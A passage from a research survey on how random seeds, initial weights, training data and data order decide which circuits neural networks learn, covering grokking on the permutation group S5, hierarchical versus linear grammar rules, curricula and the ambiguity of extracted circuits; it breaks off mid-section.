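When Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings to a minimal right subspace at every training step, the median run on S5 reached 95% test accuracy at step 150 instead of step 64,050. The delay disappeared for all 20 seeds. When they projected the embeddings only once, before training, the networks took 240 to 270 steps. The effect also appeared on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with up to twelve layers.

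Controls show that the choice of subspace matters, not only its size. Networks restricted to a random subspace of the same dimension never fitted the training set, and those given half of an irrep's dimensions never generalized. Limiting the embeddings to 48 or fewer dimensions without specifying which ones gave no speedup.

A partial head start also helped. Before seeing the data, Jeong and colleagues wrote down five candidate formulas for how the grokking step τ would depend on α, the share of the initial embedding inside the right subspace. The one that fitted best was

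τ = t₀ + Cα⁻ᵖ,

where t₀, C and p are fitted constants. In their main set of seeds p was 3.2, so doubling α would cut the part of the delay above t₀ about ninefold. They fitted the formula only to runs whose starting weights they had altered, and it put the median for ordinary runs at step 63,158, within 1.4% of the true value. The exact exponent is less reliable, since a second set of seeds gave 4.4.

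The opposite experiment used only an unfaithful set of irreps. Some permutations then have identical embeddings, and no later layer can recover the difference. The best a network can do is give the most common answer for each group of indistinguishable input pairs. The share of pairs this gets right is an upper limit on accuracy, regardless of the network's depth or training time. With only the sign irrep, for example, 60 equally likely answers remain, so the limit is 1/60.

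Jeong and colleagues tested 163 combinations of group, task and unfaithful set. The tasks included simple products and expressions such as aba⁻¹. The limits covered three orders of magnitude. Accuracy leveled off at values that differed from these limits by 3.0% on average and never by more than 20%. On S5, networks without any faithful irrep got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, close to the 144 expected at a rate of 1/60. Networks that also lacked the sign irrep got 75 right, compared with an expected 72. All ten seeds gave the same counts, which depended only on which pairs were in the test set.

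The limits follow from counting and would hold for any learning method, so they are weak evidence about which circuits gradient descent tends to find. As Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, the claim that the delay is a search for the right subspace rests on the timing results. Restricted networks generalized without weight decay, so weight decay is not needed to build the circuit once the alternatives are unavailable. In unrestricted networks, however, changing the gradient noise and weight decay moved the grokking step between 45,700 and 137,600, and most of that range came from weight decay.

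### The long stay on the sign irrep

To see what happens during the delay, Jeong and colleagues split the scores of the 20 ordinary networks into a part that follows the irreps and a remainder, which turned out to be the memorized answers. At step 10,000, the sign irrep made up 96% of the part that follows the irreps. For much of the delay, the only general rule in the network could not exceed an accuracy of 1/60. The irrep that eventually won grew later, while the sign irrep stayed at about the same strength. In the median run, the winner overtook the sign irrep, then the memorized part fell to zero, and then test accuracy finished rising.

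Rotating the embeddings toward the right subspace made the delay 2.2 times shorter when done at step 5,000 and 1.4 times shorter when done at step 30,000. This is good evidence that the slow movement of the embeddings causes the delay. Networks could generalize before that movement was complete, though. At 95% test accuracy, the median network had only 54.5% of its embedding in the right subspace. The median rose to 90.5% by the end of training, but eight of the 20 runs ended between 33% and 58% and still generalized fully.

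Networks trained in other setups may not stay on the sign irrep for long. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 20 two-layer transformers on half of the S5 table, in small batches. For each neuron, Sivasankar found the irrep, excluding one-dimensional ones, that best matched the neuron's average response to each answer. In all 20 runs, at least 60% of neurons agreed on one irrep before the network generalized, and in ten runs they agreed before it had memorized its training set. At that point, the one-dimensional irreps accounted for only about 10% of the response pattern. The measure doesn't record which irrep the neurons agree on, so it can't show which of the two four-dimensional irreps wins. Sivasankar also cautions that memorization preceded generalization in every run that generalized, so an early signal is weak evidence that a particular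 circuit has formed.

### A tie that always breaks the same way

The same four-dimensional irrep won in all 20 of Jeong and colleagues' ordinary runs. They identify it as the irrep behind the coset circuit, which is the standard irrep. If standard and standard-times-sign were equally likely to win, all 20 runs would agree only about once in 500,000 times. But 20 runs cannot rule out rare exceptions. If standard-times-sign won 14% of the time, it would still have a 5% chance of not winning any of 20 runs.

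In runs from random initial weights, the winner did not depend on which of the two irreps was larger at the start. Jeong and colleagues tested whether the usual loser would win if it had a larger share of the initial embedding. A random start gives each of the two irreps about 13.3%. When the usual loser started with 15%, it won three runs out of ten, and with 18% it won all ten.

Ordinary seeds never changed the winner because they vary the initial shares too little to overcome the standard irrep's advantage. With 256-dimensional embeddings, as in the set-up that these experiments followed, an irrep's initial share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points, so a share of 15% is six standard deviations above the average. If the other irreps shrink in proportion to make room, a 15% share makes the usual loser about 15% larger than its rival, measured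 by squared size, and an 18% share makes it about 43% larger. The standard irrep's advantage is therefore equivalent to a head start of between about 15% and 43%, which an experimenter can reverse by changing the initial shares.

### Varied outcomes or a uniform one

The two studies appear to conflict, since one found sets of irreps that differ from seed to seed and the other found the same winner every time. The network design is unlikely to explain the difference, because Stander and colleagues copied the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues (two 256-dimensional embeddings, 128 hidden neurons, 40% of the table for training and a weight decay of 1.0), and Jeong and colleagues followed Stander and colleagues.

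The two studies counted very different things. Chughtai and colleagues recorded even faint traces of an irrep, since their threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.005, corresponds to 0.0025% of the variance in the scores. Jeong and colleagues recorded which of the two four-dimensional irreps was stronger. A network with the sign irrep, a strong standard irrep, a weak standard-times-sign irrep and a five-dimensional irrep would be an unusual outcome in the first study but would count as another win for the standard irrep in the second.

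The 128 networks of Stander and colleagues support this reading. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign irrep and some neurons that respond to where a permutation sends a single object. A function that depends only on where one object goes is a combination of the trivial and standard irreps, so all 128 networks contained the standard irrep. Many also had neurons for other subgroups, in proportions that differed from run to run. The standard irrep seems to be a reliable part of the solution in this design, while the additional irreps vary with the seed.

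The result may not carry over to other designs. Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers on S5. Two learned sign and standard, and the other two learned sign and standard-times-sign. If exceptions were equally likely in both designs and 24 runs had two exceptions, both would fall among the four transformers only about 2% of the time. This is suggestive, but the comparison includes very few transformers and draws on two studies that used different measures.

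Results on S6, the group of permutations of six objects, are also evidence against a general preference for the standard irrep. Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers on S6. None learned the standard irrep, which has five dimensions, but all four learned another five-dimensional irrep. S6 is the only permutation group with a relabeling of its elements that preserves the multiplication table but does not come from renaming the objects. This relabeling exchanges the standard irrep with one of the other five-dimensional irreps, so those two must win equally often in random runs. No such relabeling exchanges the two four-dimensional irreps of S5, so symmetry allows one of them to win every time but does not determine which.

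### How the five explanations fare

| Explanation | What it gets right on S5 | What it gets wrong or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The task leaves few options | The sign irrep never suffices, and the accuracy limits hold | 124 sets of irreps remain possible |
| Training prefers cheap circuits | The standard irrep needs the fewest neurons | By margin, standard-times-sign should win |
| Training prefers circuits with many weight settings | Small circuits leave more neurons spare, which favors the standard irrep | A head start should not change the winner |
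| The fastest-growing circuit wins | The sign irrep comes first, and a head start can change the winner | The two four-dimensional irreps have equal scores |
| Early learning constrains later learning | An early sign circuit removes the standard irrep's handicap | It gives the standard irrep no advantage |

The cheap-circuit explanation depends on what counts as cheap. The margin-maximization theorem of Morwani and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires far more than the 128 neurons in these experiments. Counting neurons works better. In the account of Wu and colleagues, the number needed is the square of the size of the irrep's smallest ρ-set (a set of points that its matrices merely shuffle). This set has 120/m points, where m is the size of the largest subgroup that leaves some vector of the irrep fixed. Stander and colleagues list which irreps each subgroup of S5 can support,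 so one can work out the numbers for all five faithful irreps:

| Irrep | Frequency in 50 runs | Margin by itself | Smallest set of points | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Among the highest | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard-times-sign | Lower | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | Lower | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | Lower | 4 | 10 | 100 |
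| Six-dimensional | Never learned | 5 | 20 | 400 |

The margins are comparable only between irreps of the same dimension, because larger matrices take more weight. The neuron counts fit both ends of the ranking, since the standard irrep is the smallest and a complete circuit for the six-dimensional one would not fit into 128 neurons. They do not fit the middle, where networks learned two five-dimensional irreps about equally often even though one needs about a third as many neurons as the other. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons, the irreps that networks learned did not change noticeably, although 32 neurons are too few for a complete circuit for anything but the standard or sign irrep. Incomplete circuits, which Wu and colleagues often found, could explain part of this. Even the widest of these networks was too small for a complete six-dimensional circuit,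 so networks with more than 400 neurons would be a better test.

An irrep that starts with a large share of the weights doesn't necessarily win either. On S5, the six-dimensional irrep starts with 30% of the weights, more than any other, but it never won in the 50 runs. A larger initial share did help in the S4 networks of He and colleagues, but those networks had squaring neurons and trained on the full multiplication table.

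Jeong and colleagues' experiments with altered starting weights are evidence against both explanations that consider only finished circuits. If training worked like a random sampler, the effect of the starting weights would fade, and a head start would not change how often each irrep won, because the number of weight settings for each would stay the same. A strict preference for the most efficient circuit also predicts the same winner from every start. Increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.10, so random exploration does not seem to drive the search. A weaker form of either explanation, in which training finds the best circuit near its starting point, could still be correct, but it would have to take the starting weights into account.

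Growth rates do better here because they predict that the sign irrep comes first and that a head start matters. But the ordering score of Marchetti and colleagues is the same for both four-dimensional irreps, so it doesn't predict which of those two comes first.

### What could break the tie

None of the five explanations accounts for why the same one of the two tied irreps always wins. Jeong and colleagues write that they do not know the reason, and no measurement so far has identified it, but the candidates can be narrowed down.

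Reversing the sign of every weight attached to an odd permutation, in both embeddings and in the output layer, turns a network that uses the standard irrep into one that uses standard-times-sign, because the two irreps differ only in the sign of the matrices for odd permutations. If each hidden unit multiplies its two inputs, the reversal multiplies the score of answer c by s(a)s(b)s(c), where a and b are the input permutations and s is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. This factor is 1 for the right answer, because s(ab) = s(a)s(b), and either 1 or −1 for a wrong one. With squared error, the target for a wrong answer is zero, so changing the sign of its score leaves the loss the same, whichever pairs are in the training set.

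The reversal also leaves the weight norm, the size of Adam's steps and the probability of each random start unchanged. So every run that ends on the standard irrep has an equally likely mirror image that ends on standard-times-sign. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) studied this kind of network, with hidden units that multiply and a squared-error loss, in *Learning words in groups*. In such a network, neither weight decay nor missing training pairs could make one irrep win more often than the other.

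The usual set-up breaks this symmetry in two places. One is cross-entropy, which penalizes high-scoring wrong answers more than low-scoring ones. It should favor standard-times-sign, which has the larger margin, so its effect is in the wrong direction. That effect also fades once the sign irrep has ruled out answers of the wrong parity, because the remaining wrong answers differ from the right one by even permutations, for which standard and standard-times-sign have identical matrices.

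The other is ReLU, which does not simply multiply its inputs, so reversing the signs changes which neurons are active. ReLU is the likelier cause, and the difference between 25 and 100 neurons in the ReLU circuits supports this. But a circuit does not grow faster just because it is smaller when finished, and it is not yet known how ReLU would turn the difference in size into an early advantage.

Changing one component at a time would test this. Repeated runs of narrow networks with multiplying units and squared error should split evenly between the two irreps. If replacing only the multiplying units with ReLUs made the standard irrep win every time, ReLU would be the cause. A second experiment could use Jeong and colleagues' projectors to keep the sign irrep out of the embeddings throughout training. The standard irrep would then have its full margin disadvantage, and standard-times-sign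 should win more often if the early sign circuit matters.

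## How training data and its order change the rule a network learns

Jeong and colleagues changed which irrep networks learned on S5 by giving the less commonly learned one a larger share of the starting weights. This requires knowing in advance what both circuits look like. Changing the training data can also change which circuit a network learns, and it doesn't require that knowledge. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain task, adding chains to the training set made networks generalize before they memorized. Grammar is useful for studying this effect because two rules can agree on every training sentence but give clearly different answers on others.

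### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "does", to the front. "The bird will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the bird chase the cat that can swim?" A network could learn two different rules from this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both move "will" here. They disagree when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary:

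| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | The bird that can sing will fly. |
| Linear rule | Can the bird that sing will fly? |
| Hierarchical rule | Will the bird that can sing fly? |

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers from 50 seeds on questions for which the hierarchical rule and the linear rule agree. They then tested the networks out of distribution, on questions for which the rules disagree. A network scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

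The training data also contained statements that the network only had to repeat. Some were center-embedded, like "The bird that can sing will fly", where a clause interrupts the main clause. Others were right-branching, like "The bird will chase the cat that can swim", where the extra clause comes at the end. Neither kind shows the network how to turn a center-embedded statement into a question.

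Even so, these statements largely determined which rule the networks learned. All the networks answered ordinary test questions perfectly. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule without center-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements were center-embedded.

Qin and colleagues explain this by the information the network needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, a verb closely follows its subject, so the last few words are usually enough. But in "The birds that chase the cat do fly", the network has to predict "do" rather than "does", although the nearest noun is "cat". To do this, it must track which subject belongs to which verb, which the hierarchical rule for questions also requires. The result fits the view that training tends to find circuits that need little weight, since a network that already tracks sentence structure may need little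 extra weight to use it for questions. But Qin and colleagues inferred the rules from accuracy and did not inspect the circuits, so they could not check whether the two tasks share a circuit.

A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the linear rule matches the verb to "peacocks" and produces "smile", while the hierarchical rule matches it to "zebra" and produces "smiles". When only 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences like this one. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule.

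### Mixed data and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues also trained networks on 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, varying the mix of statements. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule noticeably less common. With 99% right-branching statements, networks consistently learned the linear rule. With mixes between these two, many runs never settled on either rule. They stayed perfectly accurate on ordinary questions, but their accuracy on the out-of-distribution test swung up and down.

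To measure these swings, they saved each network every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation,

TV = (1/T) Σ |A_t − A_(t−1)|,

where A_t is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation of 0, and one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 0.6.

In every mixture, the stable runs ended at 0% or 100%, and none of them settled on using each rule half the time. The data changed how many runs became stable and how many of those learned each rule. With 10% right-branching statements, for example, some stable runs learned the linear rule and others learned the hierarchical one.

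Training can also be stable when a network learns neither rule. Qin and colleagues found this by varying the number of different sentence structures among center-embedded statements. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen or very similar ones. On other structures, they scored about 25%, the same as random guessing. With 5 to 20 structures, training became unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule and applied it to unfamiliar structures too.

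The rule a network uses early in training also does not reliably predict the one it ends with. On the original version of the dataset, every run scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test when its training loss leveled off, so all of them had learned the linear rule first. Many later moved toward the hierarchical rule, some after large swings. Early learning may still explain why some runs kept the linear rule.

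### Seeds that agree in distribution and disagree outside it

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already shown how much a language model trained on ordinary text can vary between random seeds. They fine-tuned the same copy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

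On new examples from the same dataset, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The out-of-distribution test contained pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a network that relies on shared words will label it as if it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Even the best network did only somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance, so the networks did not divide cleanly into those that had learned grammar and those that had not.

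McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to training, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports part of this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the networks that did relatively well on this kind of test and those that relied on shared words lie in separate low-loss regions. This finding doesn't show why a run ended up in one region rather than the other.

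### Two clusters and a sudden jump

Averages can be misleading when some training runs succeed and others fail. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to reports that language models suddenly gain abilities at a certain size. Most such reports are based on one or a few runs at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

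Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% in a slightly larger network:

| Share of successful runs | Average score | Score of the median run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 90% |

The average score rises by 16 points and the median by 80, although successful runs still score 90% and failed runs still score 10%. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the score rise from 10% to 90%, a 16% chance of seeing it fall from 90% to 10%, and a 48% chance of seeing no change. Reliably detecting the change in how often runs succeed would take nearly 100 runs of each size.

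The addition networks behaved much like this. Their most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually, except that successful runs first appeared suddenly. Two-layer networks did not succeed, but some three-layer networks did, which suggests the task requires a minimum depth. Above that depth, scale mainly changed how often training found the solution and how well the solution worked.

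Zhao and colleagues still saw the two clusters when they used the loss on the worst-predicted digit, which changes smoothly as a network improves. They checked this because the clusters could have come from the original scoring, in which a single wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong.

They found similar clusters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, using a different seed for each of 80 runs, and trained it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With 5% MMLU data, nearly all runs scored close to zero. With 10%, some runs still scored close to zero while others reached at least 25%, the score for random guessing. With more than 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. The clusters therefore mostly separate networks that had learned to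 answer in the multiple-choice format from networks that had not. A model three times as large learned the format in every run with 10% MMLU data.

For question formation, larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but it was sometimes the wrong rule. When 90% of the statements were center-embedded, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the out-of-distribution test, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%.

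The data strongly affected the share of runs that learned each rule but did not remove the randomness. With 10% center-embedded statements, Zhao and colleagues found that some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. A few runs still learned the linear rule when every statement was center-embedded, perhaps because the statements were not varied enough. These results are hard to explain by ranking finished circuits on a fixed measure such as weight norm or free energy. If training always produced the better-ranked rule, runs with different seeds should learn different rules only near the mixture at which the two rules tie, but they did so in mixtures that were far apart. Explanations based on growth rates or early learning fit these results better, because they allow small differences between starting points to decide the result even when the two rules are not tied.

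### Separating the order of the data from its content

The experiments on grammar changed the content of the training data. A curriculum is a planned order of training examples. Many curriculum experiments change the content as well as the order, so they cannot show whether the order matters.

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a standard transformer failed to learn a four-step task when it trained only on four-step examples, but learned it when the data also included one-step and two-step examples. The three kinds were mixed evenly throughout training, so the easier examples helped without coming first. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), attention concentrated on the correct earlier steps of a problem after training with a curriculum, whereas much of it went to incorrect steps after direct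 training on the full problem. But the learning rate for direct training was also 1,000 times higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curriculum.

A cleaner experiment keeps the examples the same and changes only their order. Modular addition with a prime modulus suits this experiment because the task favors no frequency, so if networks keep learning the same one, something else must be the cause.

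*The Order Is The Message* reports such a case with modulus 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 pairs, or 0.3% of the full table. In one condition, the pairs were sorted so that the first number, a, rose in steps of 99. Frequency 101 became the strongest frequency in the embeddings for all six seeds, although each seed had different initial weights and a different random set of pairs.

At frequency 101, adding 99 to a rotates its angle by 99 × 101/9,973 of a turn, or 360.9 degrees. Neighboring values of a in the sorted data therefore have almost the same angle, so successive gradient steps can push the weights for this frequency in similar directions instead of canceling out.

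The order also affected whether the network generalized at all:

| Order of the training pairs | Result for the main seed |
|---|---|
| Sorted in steps of 99, repeated every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | Chance level after 5,000 epochs |

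These differences are unusually large because the network was trained on so little of the table. In a preliminary run with modulus 97 and 26.5% of the pairs, networks generalized even when the order was reshuffled every epoch, and repeating the same order made them only about 20% faster. The main experiment is good evidence that data order can determine which member of a circuit family a network learns. It cannot show whether the network would keep that circuit if it were later trained in another order, because the same order was repeated until the end.

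Evidence from image classifiers is much more limited. In *Why Does It Look There?* (2026), two networks trained on different data orders used different parts of handwritten digits to distinguish 2 from 7. With only two runs, ordinary variation between seeds could explain the difference.

### When later steps erase the order

Whether the order of the training data has a lasting effect can depend on the learning rate. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on the same problems written in two incompatible conventions, one of which was deliberately mathematically wrong. Chen tested ten orders, ranging from complete mixing to all the examples in one convention followed by all those in the other. Chen ran each order with three seeds, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that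 fell gradually to zero.

A model with one weight shows why this could matter. Suppose that examples in convention A pull the weight w toward 1 and examples in convention B pull it toward 0, with each step covering a fraction η of the remaining distance:

w ← w + η(y − w), where y is 1 for A and 0 for B.

If the data alternates between ten steps of A and ten of B, a constant η of 0.1 eventually makes w swing between 0.26 and 0.74, so its final value depends heavily on which block came last. If η has fallen gradually to 0.001, w swings only between 0.4975 and 0.5025, and the last block hardly matters. But if all of A comes before all of B, w can end near 0 whether η is constant or falling, because training on B moves w toward 0 for half the run.

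Chen observed the same pattern in the share of answers that followed one of the conventions. For eight of the orders that alternated or mixed the conventions, this share varied by 0.22 with a constant learning rate and by 0.04 with a falling one. With the falling rate, the share was still 0.87 for the order with two complete blocks, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the other orders. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did not meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for comparing orders, so the result may not generalize.

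The order of the training data changed which convention the model preferred much more than how many problems it could solve in one convention or the other. Across 12 arrangements of the data, combined accuracy in the two conventions varied by no more than 9.7%. A test that accepted only one convention would have made this change in preference look like a large change in ability. Chen measured only answers, so models with different preferences could still be using the same circuits.

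### Curricula that change the circuit

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of curricula and circuits. In its first task, a two-layer transformer received four strings of five symbols, either all followed by their first symbol or all followed by their last, and had to apply the same rule to a fifth string. If the rule was to copy the last symbol, the answer for "pldrm" would be "m".

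One group of networks trained on an even mixture of the two rules throughout. The other started with 90% copy-last sequences and moved gradually to an even mixture. All 100 networks with the uneven start learned to apply both rules to new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the even mixture throughout did. Most of the remaining networks memorized their training sequences and chose randomly between the first and last symbols on new ones.

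Bruijns and colleagues compared the circuits of the networks that had succeeded. They replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removes information about the particular input. In networks trained on the even mixture, accuracy fell to 51.9% for copy-first and 42.9% for copy-last, so both rules depended on this layer. In networks with the uneven start, accuracy fell to 2.06% for copy-first but stayed at 99.1% for copy-last.

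To trace the information more precisely, they relabeled the four examples using the other rule, which made the network give that rule's answer. They then reset one internal signal at a time to its value on the original input and measured how much of the original accuracy returned. The table shows the results for two second-layer signals: the keys, which help set which positions the attention heads attend to, and the input to the ordinary neurons.

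| Restored signal | Even mixture: copy-first | Even mixture: copy-last | Uneven start: copy-first | Uneven start: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Input to neurons | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

After training on an even mix of the two rules, the network used the same pathway for both. When training began with mostly copy-last sequences, copy-last relied mainly on the neurons and copy-first mainly on attention, with considerable overlap. This fits the view that early learning shapes later learning. A network trained first on mostly copy-last sequences can learn that rule through a simple pathway, then add a second pathway when copy-first sequences become common.

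When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to refuse one of the two tasks, networks with a shared pathway also refused the other task for a while, but those with separate pathways rarely did. In a wider set of two-layer networks, which included some that had developed separate circuits despite even training, networks with more specialized circuits tended to make fewer mistaken refusals (a correlation of −0.70). In four-layer networks the correlation was only −0.21.

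However, the uneven start also changed the total amount of each kind of data. According to the paper's schedule, copy-first made up about a third of all training sequences instead of half. A constant mixture of 85% and 15% also worked in all five seeds for each direction, though more slowly, and reduced mistaken refusals. An uneven mixture may help because the network learns the more common rule first. If so, the order in which the network learns the rules matters, but the data does not have to arrive in that order.

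### An early advantage that survives fine-tuning

Bruijns and colleagues' second task avoids this problem. Four-layer transformers learned short descriptions of people, some of which broke rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". The share of rule-breaking descriptions rose from 5% to 80% in one schedule, stayed at 40% in another, and fell from 80% to 5% in a third. The total number of rule-breaking descriptions was the same in all three. After 800 epochs, all the networks trained for another 200 epochs on data without rule-breaking descriptions. Each schedule had 20 seeds.

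When the networks wrote descriptions freely after this fine-tuning, they almost never broke the rules, whatever their earlier schedule had been. Direct tests, which gave the network a name such as Alice and asked for the job, revealed a difference:

| Share of rule-breaking data before fine-tuning | Rule-following on direct tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | Good |
| Rising from 5% to 80% | About as good |
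| 40% throughout | Worse |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | About as poor as with 80% throughout |
| 80% throughout | Poor |

The early data affected the networks in a way that their behavior before fine-tuning did not show. At that point, the networks on the falling schedule, which had just seen the least rule-breaking data, followed the rule better than those on the rising schedule, which had just seen the most. Fine-tuning reversed this ranking, which recent data cannot explain.

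Part of the difference was in the first attention layer. This layer attended more to the word that triggered a rule in networks trained on the rising schedule than in networks trained with a constant 40%. Blocking that attention also reduced rule-following more in the rising-schedule networks. Bruijns and colleagues suggest that the early data had a lasting effect because the first layer settles before later layers. If it settles while nearly all the data follows the rules, later training may build on it instead of replacing it.

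Training a language model on a different kind of data first can have similar lasting effects. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial formal languages before natural text. Attention heads that developed during the first stage remained crucial for the models' performance on grammar tests. A model with a billion weights also needed 33% less training data to reach the same loss on natural language. However, the comparison models never saw the formal languages, so the experiment does not show that those languages had to come first.

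### Subtasks within a single input

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, used another kind of curriculum, which arranges examples within each input. The main task was to calculate b^(a^x) modulo 59, where a and b stayed fixed within an input and the network had to infer them from examples. A smaller case with modulus 7 shows the steps. If a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, then a^x is 9, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. The answer is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. (The exponent can be reduced modulo 6 because powers of 5 repeat every six steps modulo 7.)

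In the curriculum condition, each input first gave examples of a^x and of b^x, then examples of the full task. In the other condition, the network saw the same kinds of examples with the same overall weight, but each input contained only one task. Lee and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read intermediate values from the networks' internal activity. The classifiers recovered the reduced exponent and b well after curriculum training, but much less well without it.

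A further test showed that some curriculum-trained networks depended on the subtasks. They failed when the subtask examples used different values of a and b from the main examples, and up to eight correct examples of the full task didn't help. Networks whose training inputs contained 16 examples of the full task and only four of each subtask improved slightly with more examples. They seemed to combine the two-step calculation with a method that learns the full task directly. The curriculum thus changed how much networks relied on each method, whereas the outcomes in question formation were all-or-nothing. But these results come from only two data seeds, and the classifiers can detect a value that the network doesn't use.

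### How few experiments test order properly

To show that data order selects a lasting circuit, an experiment has to keep the examples the same, inspect the network's internal workings and then train all the networks identically for some time. Few studies do all three:

| Experiment | Only the order or grouping changed? | Looked inside the network? | Identical training afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
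| Rules about people (Bruijns and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a difference remained |
| Copying symbols (Bruijns and colleagues) | No, the totals also changed | Yes | Yes, an even mixture for the last 30 epochs, and the circuits stayed separate |
| Addition modulo 9,973 (*The Order Is The Message*) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subtasks within an input (Lee and colleagues) | Yes, within inputs | Yes | No |
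| Two conflicting conventions (Chen) | Yes | No | No |
| Formal languages first (Hu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, on natural text, and the early heads remained important |

Mutlu's experiment with digits learned in different orders comes close, but it compared the networks' internal activity and not their circuits.

The rule task is therefore the only experiment here that meets all three conditions, and it used small transformers and an artificial language. Its internal measurements compare only the rising schedule with the constant one. Taking the same measurements in networks trained on the falling schedule would show whether early rule-breaking data prevents the first-layer circuit from forming, or whether the circuit forms later and the network relies on it less.

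## Whether language models trained from different seeds share mechanisms

Researchers can't list the possible circuits of a language model in advance, as they can for S5, so they have to extract circuits from trained models and compare them. Even two circuits extracted from the same model can differ.

### One network, many circuit descriptions

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing or replacing everything outside it and checking whether it still gives the network's answers. Many circuits in the same network can pass this test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that got every answer right.

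Each of these circuits also had many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues interpreted a neuron by looking for a logic gate that matched its activity. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if activity of 1 or more counts as "on", and AND if only activity of 2 does. Both interpretations fit perfectly. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

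They then tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 ways to match one of these algorithms to the network's activity, and both algorithms had perfect matches. Whenever they changed an intermediate value, the network's output changed as it would in the algorithm.

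As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Many of these circuits may differ only in parts that hardly matter, but Méloux and colleagues found that keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so a model trained on many tasks may be somewhat less ambiguous.

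In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in real language models. They studied Pythia, a family of openly released models trained on the same large collection of text. They used one trained model at each of five sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each input contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target word next.

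To extract a circuit, they used an algorithm that tests the connections between attention heads and neuron layers one at a time. It discards a connection if replacing the signal it carries changes the output by less than a fixed amount. They ran it three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

Repeated extractions from the same model often produced different circuits. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

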